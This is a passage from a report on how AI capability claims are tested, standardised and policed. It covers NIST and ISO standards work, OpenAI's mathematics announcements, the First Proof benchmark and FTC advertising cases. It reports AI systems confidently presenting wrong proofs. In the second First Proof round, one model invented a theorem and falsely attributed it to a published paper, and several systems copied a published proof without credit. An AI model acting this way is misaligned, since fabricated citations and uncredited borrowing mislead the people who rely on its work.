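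The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says that evaluations increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to take account of readers without technical training. Those readers are the most likely to accept a launch score without questioning it.

The effect of these comments is not yet clear. No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the international network's guidance still linked to the first draft in July. NIST has meanwhile started work on related subjects. On 24 November, it released a draft on measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do, and is accepting comments until 22 February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

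### Joining a standards committee

Anyone can email NIST a comment, but formal international standards are harder to influence. The main committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its members are countries, represented by their national standards bodies, so a researcher can't join directly.

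A British researcher would start with the AI committee of BSI, the national standards body. An American would join the equivalent US committee, which charges its members a fee. The national body can then nominate the researcher as an expert to one of SC 42's working groups, which write the text. Experts are supposed to contribute their own knowledge rather than argue for their country's or employer's position.

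A new standard begins with a proposal that member countries vote on. If they approve it, a working group writes a draft and circulates it to the national bodies. Commenters use a form to identify the clause, explain the problem and propose new wording, and the working group must record what it did with each comment. This gives a well-prepared researcher a chance to influence the standard, since a committee short of time may accept a precise replacement sentence that solves the problem.

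The countries then vote on a nearly finished draft. It passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Individual experts have no vote at this stage, so a researcher who loses an argument in the working group has to persuade their national committee to object.

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, works in much the same way. National delegations send experts, comment on drafts and vote, but larger countries' votes count for more. European law also lets organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses take part without a vote.

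ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISO/IEC 24029-2, on using mathematical proofs to assess the robustness of neural networks, took roughly that long and came out in August 2023. During that time, OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI now releases models more often. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra all came out in 2026, about two months apart. At that rate, OpenAI would release well over a dozen models before a standard proposed today was published.

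Delays in setting standards do the most harm to standards that name particular tests, because models may have mastered the tests by the time the standard is ready. However, a rule that developers must report the number of attempts behind a score would have been useful in 2020 and would still be useful now. Until a standard exists, each developer can follow its own practices and may get used to them.

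NIST is trying to shorten the standards process with "zero drafts". It collects comments from anyone interested, writes a full text and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The first two cover AI testing and public documentation of models and datasets. NIST expects the texts to change again once they reach a formal committee. For researchers without the time or money for years of meetings, this may be the easiest way to influence an international standard, since the first complete draft often determines the standard's structure.

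### How a voluntary standard gains force

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a European standard can get a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This applies once the European Commission has accepted the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A company may ignore the standard, but then has to show by other means that it meets the requirements. Most companies will probably prefer to follow the standard, so the wording that JTC 21 agrees on matters a great deal.

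Government buyers can also pressure developers to follow guidance. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US agencies, agreed to work with NIST on evaluating AI models before agencies use them. The two planned "guidelines and checklists" for other agencies, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. A developer that wants federal customers would have good reason to produce evidence that fits them.

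The GSA had separately proposed a contract clause that would let the government run its own evaluations of a supplier's AI. This could be more useful than a reporting rule for checking capability claims, because the buyer could test the version it is paying for. However, the tests would also cover "unsolicited ideological content", so the standard for suppliers would depend partly on the administration's politics. The GSA did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it would publish the results.

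Private buyers can do the same on a smaller scale. A law firm could make Larkspur promise in its contract that it tested the product according to NIST AI 800-2. If Larkspur had quoted its best run without saying so, the firm could claim breach of contract, even though NIST can't penalise anyone.

### The EU's code of practice

JTC 21's first standards are mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models like GPT-6 Astra, the EU relies on a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and until European standards exist, a company can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act.

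Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and about a thousand people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

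The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer has to send a report on each one to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe the evaluations and their results, explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and describe conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from independent outside evaluators.

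An appendix requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. This means the result must follow from the test, carry over to real conditions and come out the same when someone repeats the test. Developers must also try about as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would.

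These rules address several gaps in earlier safety claims. OpenAI did not tell METR which results would have put gpt-oss in the "High" category, but a signatory has to give the AI Office its reasoning and the conditions that would undermine it. The public gains much less, because the full report goes to the regulator. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps with the risks, and it does not have to change its launch posts.

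### Who sits on the committees

Critics worry that companies will write the rules for their own products. In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% of them worked for companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. The figures don't show who speaks most or whose wording ends up in the standards, and a small European software firm may want different rules than Microsoft does. Still, a large company can afford to send staff to meetings for three years, and one with offices in several countries can place employees in several national delegations. A university researcher usually has to fit the work around teaching and gets little academic credit for it.

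NIST's process is more open to outsiders but harder to check. NIST wrote that the draft reflects its experience evaluating models with leading American AI organisations. That is a reasonable way to learn what works, but without the comments or a final text, outsiders cannot tell whether companies got NIST to weaken a demanding practice.

The usual argument for including company employees on standards committees is that they know the most about the tests, and it is a good one. OpenAI's researchers found that two settings were lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and a committee without people like them could easily write a rule that makes tests less accurate. Few universities can afford to run the largest models thousands of times.

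But people who know how to run a test don't necessarily know what readers need to be told about it. The housing alliance knew what discrimination looks like in a home search, which a developer's evaluation team might not. Company staff also have an interest in how much they must disclose. Their knowledge is a good reason to include them when a committee decides how to measure something, but a weaker reason to give them a majority when it decides what companies have to publish.

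### Rules about tests and rules about advertising

Nearly all of these documents cover how to run a test or what to write in a report on it. A rule about advertising would cover what a company may tell customers about the result. For example, it could require that a headline score come from the version on sale, or that a comparison use the same settings for every model.

Other industries have rules for how companies word claims about their products. ISO 14021, an international standard for companies' environmental claims about their own products, rules out vague phrases such as "environmentally friendly" and sets conditions for specific terms like "recyclable". An AI equivalent might forbid "the world's most intelligent model" and define when a company may write "human-level".

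No standards body appears to have written a rule on what developers may claim their models can do. NIST's Practice 3.3 comes closest, since it concerns the claims people make from evaluation results, but it is voluntary advice to technical staff. The international network left the interpretation of results out of its guidance. NIST's zero draft on documentation does cover material for the public. According to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*, it offers templates for describing models and datasets. These would be more useful for system cards than for marketing slogans.

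Larkspur could therefore follow every practice in its technical report and still put "reviews contracts like an experienced lawyer" at the top of its launch post. Any penalty for that sentence would have to come from general advertising law, which applies to AI companies as it does to any other seller.

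## Mathematicians and OpenAI's claims of solved problems

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the list of those problems, replied that other people had already solved them. He got the executive to withdraw the claim within days, without relying on a standard, a contract or access to the company's models. Over the following year, OpenAI's models produced mathematics that Bloom and others found impressive, and the company changed how it announced such results. Mathematicians also set up their own test of AI systems and wrote a declaration on how companies use mathematics.

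### Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems and offered cash prizes for solving some of them. Bloom's website lists 1,103, with references to papers that solve them, according to Sherwood News. If Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves a problem, he marks it "open".

The claim grew over three posts on X, according to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). On 12 October, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on 11 more. Finally, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that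 GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

Both of the later posts gave the correct number. Sellke's "listed as open" was also accurate, because Bloom's site listed the problems that way, but Weil changed it to "previously unsolved", which was false. "Found solutions" could mean either finding existing solutions or producing new proofs. Since an unsolved problem has no existing solution to find, readers naturally assumed that GPT-5 had produced ten proofs.

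Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he personally had not known about, he explained, and "open" on his site meant nothing more than that. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied to Weil, "This is embarrassing." By 20 October, Weil had deleted the post and OpenAI staff who had spread it had apologised, as reported by Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

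GPT-5's literature search was still useful. Papers on the same question often use different terms, so a keyword search can easily miss them. The model had found ten that a specialist had missed. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao considered this kind of tedious work the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Bloom was also impressed by the search and told OpenAI there was "no need to describe it as something it's not".

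### Why Bloom's correction worked

Bloom had an advantage few critics of AI companies have, because he had defined the word that OpenAI's claim depended on. METR never found out exactly what OpenAI meant by "High" risk, and Greg Brockman left "AGI" too vague for anyone to refute him. Bloom settled the dispute by explaining what "open" meant on his own website, and anyone who doubted him could look up the ten papers.

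OpenAI's own researchers could hardly defend the claim either, since Bubeck had described the first result correctly a few days earlier. The claim was also easy to withdraw because Weil had made it in a social media post. OpenAI didn't have to correct a launch table or explain itself to customers who had bought a product because of the claim.

Rivals helped spread the correction. Hassabis and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, both had an obvious interest in embarrassing OpenAI. LeCun joked that the company's researchers had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Their motives mattered little because the facts were easy to check. Bloom also replied soon after Weil's post, so the first news stories included his explanation. Many journalists covering the health press releases and the GPT-6 Astra launch, by contrast, had only the institution's version when they wrote.

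Deleting a post is a poor way to correct it, though. People who had seen the claim and moved on would not have noticed the deletion. The correction also relied on one volunteer who happened to be paying attention.

### First Proof

Bloom could check Weil's claim quickly because the solutions were already in print. A new proof takes much longer to check, and somebody also has to find out whether the model copied it from an obscure paper. Daniel Spielman, a mathematician and computer scientist at Yale University, complained that almost all papers about using language models for mathematics came from the companies that make the models. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he told Howlett (2026) in *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*.

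In February 2026, Spielman and ten other mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a test of ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, small results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. The team had solved each question in about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk.

The team used unpublished answers to prevent the confusion of the previous October, since models couldn't find them in existing papers. It posted the answers in encrypted form and promised to reveal them on 13 February, about a week after releasing the questions. This showed that the team had the answers in advance without giving them away, and the deadline limited how long people could spend helping the models. Anyone could try the questions, unlike those of FrontierMath, which are mostly private. The mathematicians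 took no funding for the project and agreed not to work for AI companies while contributing to it.

These precautions did not fully work. An archived copy of the mathematician Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the first proof, though the models still could not fill in the gaps. A proof nearly identical to the ninth also already existed. In the organisers' own tests, the best public models gave confident proofs of all ten statements, but only those of the ninth and tenth were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Amateurs and professionals who spent the week connecting several models solved one more.

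### The proof OpenAI stopped defending

OpenAI tried the ten problems with an unreleased model that it was still training. On 14 February it posted attempts at all ten, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had "a high chance of being correct". Mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one. Six days later, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, based on the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis, it now believed its proof for problem 2 was wrong, but it still stood by five others.

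Five of OpenAI's solutions appeared to be correct when Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reviewed the first round. Google DeepMind's Aletheia system seemed to have solved six problems, although experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies had at least partly solved eight of the ten problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said he had not expected AI to do so well, but that the models "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

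It was harder to establish how much of the work OpenAI's model had done alone. The company disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, and had asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts commented on them. For some problems, staff picked the best of several attempts. The Stack reported that the staff had not kept clear records of the transcripts. Pachocki conceded that the method "leaves a lot to be desired", according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Google said that Aletheia had worked without human intervention, but the organisers could not verify that.

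The five proofs are good evidence of what OpenAI's researchers and the model could do together in a week, but weaker evidence of what the model could do without help. Still, OpenAI handled its mistake much better than it had in October. It said which proof it no longer believed was correct and listed the flaws in its method, on a page that is still available.

### A stricter second round

The organisers decided to run the next test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, accepted only systems built on models that the public could use. Each system got the ten problems once, with no further human input, and had 24 hours to answer. The organisers ran the systems on rented computers, kept logs of the models' output and reasoning, and published everything.

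Thirty specialists then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. In borderline cases, the organisers told the specialists to ask themselves whether they would trust another mathematician's correction without seeing it. If not, the revision was major and the solution failed.

OpenAI was the only big company to accept these terms, according to Castelvecchi (2026) in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. It entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three academic teams entered harnesses, here meaning software that makes one or more models check and improve their answers. The rules excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos because the public could not use them. Moskowitz reported in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers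 also turned down offers to test companies' internal models.

First Proof's organisers did not test companies' internal models because they mainly wanted to tell mathematicians what to expect from the tools available to them. As a result, First Proof can't check many of the companies' most striking mathematical claims, which are about unreleased models. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who runs informal tests of his own, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked the internal models to be tested, to find out what the most advanced models could do.

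Anthropic and OpenAI both donated money, which the organisers spent on creating problems and grading solutions. The editorial board got none of it.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | The participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who judged the answers | Mathematicians in informal discussion | 30 referees | 30 referees |
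| Public model without a harness | 2 correct | 4 or 5 correct (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, $117) | 7 correct (GPT-6 Astra, $36) |
| Best result | About 6 correct (Google's Aletheia) | 6 or 7 correct (ProofCouncil, $3,186) | 9 correct (ProofCouncil, $1,888) |

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* explained that the June scores vary by a point because some solutions were on the border between minor and major revisions. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, lost its answer to the sixth problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers thought the answer would plausibly have passed.

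The referees' reports are much more informative than the scores. ProofCouncil solved a problem about random processes in a new way and proved a slightly stronger result than the human solution did. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem, attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, and easily deduced the answer from it. The invented theorem was essentially the statement the model was supposed to prove.

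Three systems solved another geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, in places even using the same letters as labels. Two of them didn't cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part. The solutions passed because the mathematics was correct, but the organisers wrote that they would have flagged a human author for plagiarism. As with the Erdős problems, a reader who looked only at the score could have mistaken a published idea for a new one.

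By the third round, in October 2026, Anthropic had entered too, and First Proof (2026) penalised wrong answers to encourage systems to admit when they had no solution. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, shortly before the second round of tests, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The problem, which dates from 1946, is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart among n points on a flat surface.

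In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. Distance 5 works better. Because 3² + 4² = 5², each point has 12 neighbours at that distance, including those three steps across and four steps up, and this gives about 6n pairs. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns the 5 into a 1. Erdős took this idea further and, for some constant C, reached about

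n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős believed that it always has to, whatever the arrangement. To prove him wrong, somebody had to find arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for larger and larger n, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

OpenAI's model did this with algebraic number theory. Mathematicians can treat the points of a square grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems with more symmetries. The crucial step was to use a more complex system each time the number of points grew, instead of taking a bigger piece of the same one. Will Sawin of Princeton University said people had probably missed this because any single system gives roughly the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that switching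 systems would help. Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI had outsiders check the proof before announcing it. Sellke, who had written one of the October posts, and his colleague Mehtaab Sawhney asked Litt, who soon concluded that it was correct. Nine mathematicians then wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI linked from its announcement. It gives a shorter version of the proof, followed by signed comments from each of the nine. Bloom had included the problem in a "Top 10" list a month earlier and had not expected AI to solve it so soon. He confirmed that AI had solved it this time, and that Erdős had offered $500 for the answer.

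The comments were mostly admiring. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, "without any hesitation". Gowers had misheard the news at first and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, while a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He added that he didn't know whether the AI had found this one that way.

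Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything about geometry and answered with "a moderated yes". OpenAI (2026) quoted this passage at length in the main text of its announcement. It left out Bloom's next paragraph, where he wrote that some specialists might be disappointed because the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools, and his point that people had significantly improved the model's proof. OpenAI did write that the mathematicians' paper gave a "substantially richer picture" than the original solution, and it linked to Bloom's full remarks.

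Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University pointed out that the announcement of one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but didn't say how many the model had failed to solve. Wood also thought that a group of experts like those who studied the model's solution could have found the counterexample if they had spent the same amount of time looking for it, though they would have had no particular reason to try. The model had also not properly credited closely related work.

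OpenAI described the solution as autonomous. According to the companion paper, the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex to improve the writing. The description therefore seems fair, and readers know what people contributed, unlike in February.

The arrangement resembles the outside reviews of risk claims, but these reviewers could see the whole proof and publish their doubts on the day of the announcement. OpenAI approached the reviewers, but the funders they list are public bodies and foundations. OpenAI has not said whether the October embarrassment led to the new practice. A connection is plausible because Sellke and Bubeck, who broke the news to Gowers, were involved.

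### The Leiden Declaration

Thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). About 60 people had discussed the subject at a conference in Leiden, in the Netherlands, in September 2025, and a smaller working group spent eight months on the text, so it was not a response to OpenAI's result. The group included Johannes Schmitt, who helped build ProofCouncil, so its members were not simply opposed to AI.

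The group was worried partly that companies announce mathematical results in press releases and blog posts on "market timelines", before other mathematicians can evaluate them, and then treat success at particular problems as a measure of a product's general reasoning. OpenAI had tried to address the first concern in May by having its proof checked. But in the announcement it also argued that the same abilities would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. The nine mathematicians had checked a proof about points on a plane, which is little evidence of how well the model would do in medicine.

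| Addressed to | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Disclose the use of AI, credit earlier work, take responsibility for errors, and help the public understand AI results |
| Mathematical organisations, publishers and funders | Insist on peer review, write rules for AI use, require computer-checked proofs where appropriate, and support laboratories independent of industry |
| Governments | Consult experts instead of relying on press releases, strengthen authors' rights, regulate the AI industry, and pay for public computing |
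| Companies and mathematicians who work with them | Meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other, and let employees speak openly about company policies |

The working group headed its advice to governments "Don't believe the hype". It also asked professional organisations to prepare for major results that arrive by unconventional routes.

More than 150 professors initially backed the declaration, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, and the list later grew to over 2,600 names. The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global organisation, endorsed it. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, said that AI could be extremely useful but that its usefulness was becoming small compared with the "huge mess around it" (Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). Journal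 editors were receiving more AI-written proofs than they could check.

Few mathematicians seem to have opposed the declaration openly, but many take a more hopeful view of AI than the one it presents. After the first round of First Proof, Litt said he expected to do the best work of his life with these tools. Arul Shankar, who also commented on the unit distance proof, concluded that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Neither was responding to the declaration. A few days before it came out, Tao appeared in an OpenAI video about how the company's products could support research. Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the declaration, called Tao generous but said it was unhealthy to keep treating one person as the voice of mathematics.

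The declaration has no means of enforcement. It acknowledges that mathematicians have recognised standing in universities and public policy but no comparable role in companies' decisions. A journal can reject a paper that doesn't disclose the use of AI, but it can't stop a company from announcing the result on its own website.

### What a proof checker can settle

Checking proofs by hand takes a lot of experts' time. In the second round of First Proof, 30 referees needed two days to grade 39 solutions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once. Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step.

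Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI had already withdrawn three other proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for new mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it got a result on roughly 9% of them. Wood had wanted this kind of figure in May because it lets readers compare successes with failures.

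A Lean proof settles whether the argument is correct, so nobody has to rely on the company's reputation or wait for a mathematician such as Thomas Bloom to notice a mistake. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If somebody translated the unit distance problem into Lean and forgot to require that the points be distinct, a model could put half of the points on one spot and half on another spot at distance 1, giving n²/4 pairs. Lean would accept the proof because it is valid for the statement as written. When Leech and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

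Correctness is also only one part of a claim about what AI can do. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) lists what else such a claim has to specify, including the cost, the amount of human supervision, the fields in which it holds and the success rate. Lean doesn't provide any of this information or show whether a proof is new. Weil's post would have been just as wrong if GPT-5 had translated the ten papers it found in October 2025 into Lean, even though every proof would have passed.

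Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each of OpenAI's results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Including failed attempts would make the cost per result about 11 times higher, if they cost as much as the successful ones. The amount of human help is even harder for outsiders to judge, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Readers have to trust the company about the rest, much as they did after the first round of First Proof.

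The importance of the results remains a matter of judgment. Leech and colleagues thought at least three results in OpenAI's release were worthy of a Fields Medal, but also noted that the "top 500" problems used to measure its success had been ranked by AI.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Checking the Lean proof took less than 48 hours, according to reports collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but its rules predate AI, and in early December its president, Martin Bridson, could not yet say who should get the money.

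## Advertising law and the evidence behind a claim

Thomas Bloom got OpenAI to withdraw a false claim about Erdős problems, but he could not make the company hand over its evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, can demand a company's test data and internal documents and prohibit claims that the evidence doesn't support. A launch post is meant to sell a model, so the ban should apply to it much as it does to a television commercial.

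### A reasonable basis before publication

US law requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they first make it, a requirement called substantiation. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, announces that its model reviews leases in half the time a lawyer needs, and only then runs a test. Larkspur would have broken the rule even if the test confirmed the claim.

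The FTC weighs six factors to decide how much evidence an advertising claim needs: the type of product, the type of claim, the benefit to consumers if the claim is true, the ease of getting evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. A developer would therefore need much stronger evidence to advertise a chatbot that checks drug doses than to advertise one that suggests birthday messages. The factors date back to a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer. The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body, also uses them, for instance in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

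Some claims, especially those about health and safety, need "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The FTC's *Decision and Order* in a 2025 case against the software company Workado defines this as tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that the profession generally accepts as giving accurate and reliable results.

An advertiser also has to support every message that customers would reasonably take from an advertisement, including unintended ones. A literally true sentence can therefore be deceptive. Larkspur's model did score 82% on LeaseBench, but a law firm would assume that the product on sale does about as well, and that product scored 64%. Larkspur could add a footnote, but it would have to be easy for customers to notice and couldn't contradict the main message.

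### Puffery and testable claims

Advertisers don't need evidence for puffery, which is praise so vague or so obviously exaggerated that reasonable customers wouldn't take it as fact. "The best coffee in town" is a typical example. Whether a claim is puffery depends mainly on whether anyone could measure it, but also on the context. Here are four claims Larkspur might make.

| Claim | Category | Reason |
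|---|---|---|
| "Working with Larkspur 3 feels like magic" | Puffery | Nobody could test it |
| "The most brilliant legal mind on the planet" | Probably puffery | It is vague and plainly exaggerated, though it would look more factual above a table of scores |
| "Finds 82% of named clauses in commercial leases" | Testable fact | Anyone with the leases and the model can check it |
| "Reviews contracts like an experienced lawyer" | Probably testable fact | Larkspur could give lawyers and the model the same contracts and compare the results |

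DoNotPay sold an AI service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the case.

OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" is harder to classify, and a court could treat it as either a boast or a factual claim. On its own, it sounds like a boast. But OpenAI printed it above a table of test results, including an Intelligence Index on which Astra came fourth of six, so a customer might reasonably read it as a summary of those results.

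The exemption for puffery also lets a company reduce its legal risk by replacing a number with a slogan. If a researcher at Larkspur objects to "82%", the marketer could change it to "astonishing accuracy", which would be safer for Larkspur but tell customers even less.

### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that marks the sentences in a text that were probably written by AI. Workado advertised that the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

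According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built, trained or properly tested the model. It used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They also tested it on other kinds of text and put all the results online.

Workado took its 98.3% from competent tests on academic text, but its customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing. On a mix of human and AI text that was not academic, the students' best result was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. The unfavourable results were public, so nobody needed to run a new experiment to discover the problem.

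The FTC's publicity was a little careless with the numbers. It contrasted the advertised 98% with an "accuracy rate" of 53% in independent testing. The tests were independent of Workado, but the model's developers had run them. The 53% is also only the share of AI-written text that the detector caught, so it doesn't measure how well the detector recognised human writing. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, with equal amounts of human and AI text, the detector must have classified about 96% of the human text correctly, because (53.2 + 95.8)/2 = 74.5.

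The FTC also wrote in the complaint that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss". This is fair for a customer who only wants to know whether the detector will catch AI-written copy. But on the same assumptions, the detector would wrongly flag about 4% of human writers, compared with half for a coin toss. The closest like-for-like comparison is 98.3% against 74.5%, a gap large enough to make the advertisement misleading.

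Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the commissioners approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. The order doesn't include a fine. For 20 years, Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. It also had to email its subscribers to tell them, "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims."

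The order lists the records Workado must keep for any evidence it relies on:

- the test procedures, and why it chose those methods and measures
- the test data, where it came from and how much of each type it contains
- how it processed the data, compared with the training data
- what it did to keep training data out of the test
- why the test data suits the way customers will use the product
- its statistical analyses, including preliminary ones

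For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must also keep any test or complaint it has that contradicts the claim or casts doubt on it. If the order applied to Larkspur, it would have to keep the four lower LeaseBench runs as well as the 82% run.

These records resemble what evaluation researchers ask developers to publish, but Workado only has to show them to the FTC. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement to post a summary of the evidence on the company's website, but the final order doesn't include it. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing too. The FTC agreed that independent tests can be useful but thought the order already did enough. Outside researchers therefore can't check Workado's next claim unless the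 company chooses to publish its data.

### The industry's own reviews of Apple and Microsoft

The advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 to review national advertising. It hears complaints from competitors and others, and it also opens its own cases, as it did with Apple and Microsoft in 2025. NAD can't fine anyone, and companies follow its recommendations voluntarily, but if a company refuses, NAD can refer it to the FTC. The table summarises the main dispute in each case.

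| | Apple Intelligence | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Available Now" | The share of users who "say they are more productive" rises from 67% by week 6 to 75% after week 10 |
| Evidence offered | Product demonstrations, support pages and press releases | A survey of 885 business users |
| NAD's objection | Several features came out months after the claim | The survey measured how productive users felt |
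| Recommended change | Don't suggest that features are available before they are | Drop the claim or disclose its basis |
| Company's response | Disagreed, but agreed to follow the recommendation | Disagreed about the wording, but agreed to follow the recommendation |

Apple promoted a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence with the iPhone 16 in September 2024. *Apple Intelligence* (2025), from the National Advertising Division (NAD), gives their release dates. The first features came out in late October, the image tools and ChatGPT integration in December, and priority notifications at the end of March 2025. The improved Siri assistant had still not been released when NAD closed the case in April. Apple permanently withdrew a commercial showing the new Siri and, under each Siri claim, added a bold notice that the feature was in development.

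Apple argued that it had disclosed the delays in a footnote, press releases and a support page. NAD replied that the footnote led to small print at the bottom of the page, that the other explanations were on separate, unlinked pages, and that all of them contradicted the claim "Available Now". A developer that discloses a model's weaknesses only in its system card could face the same objection to its launch post.

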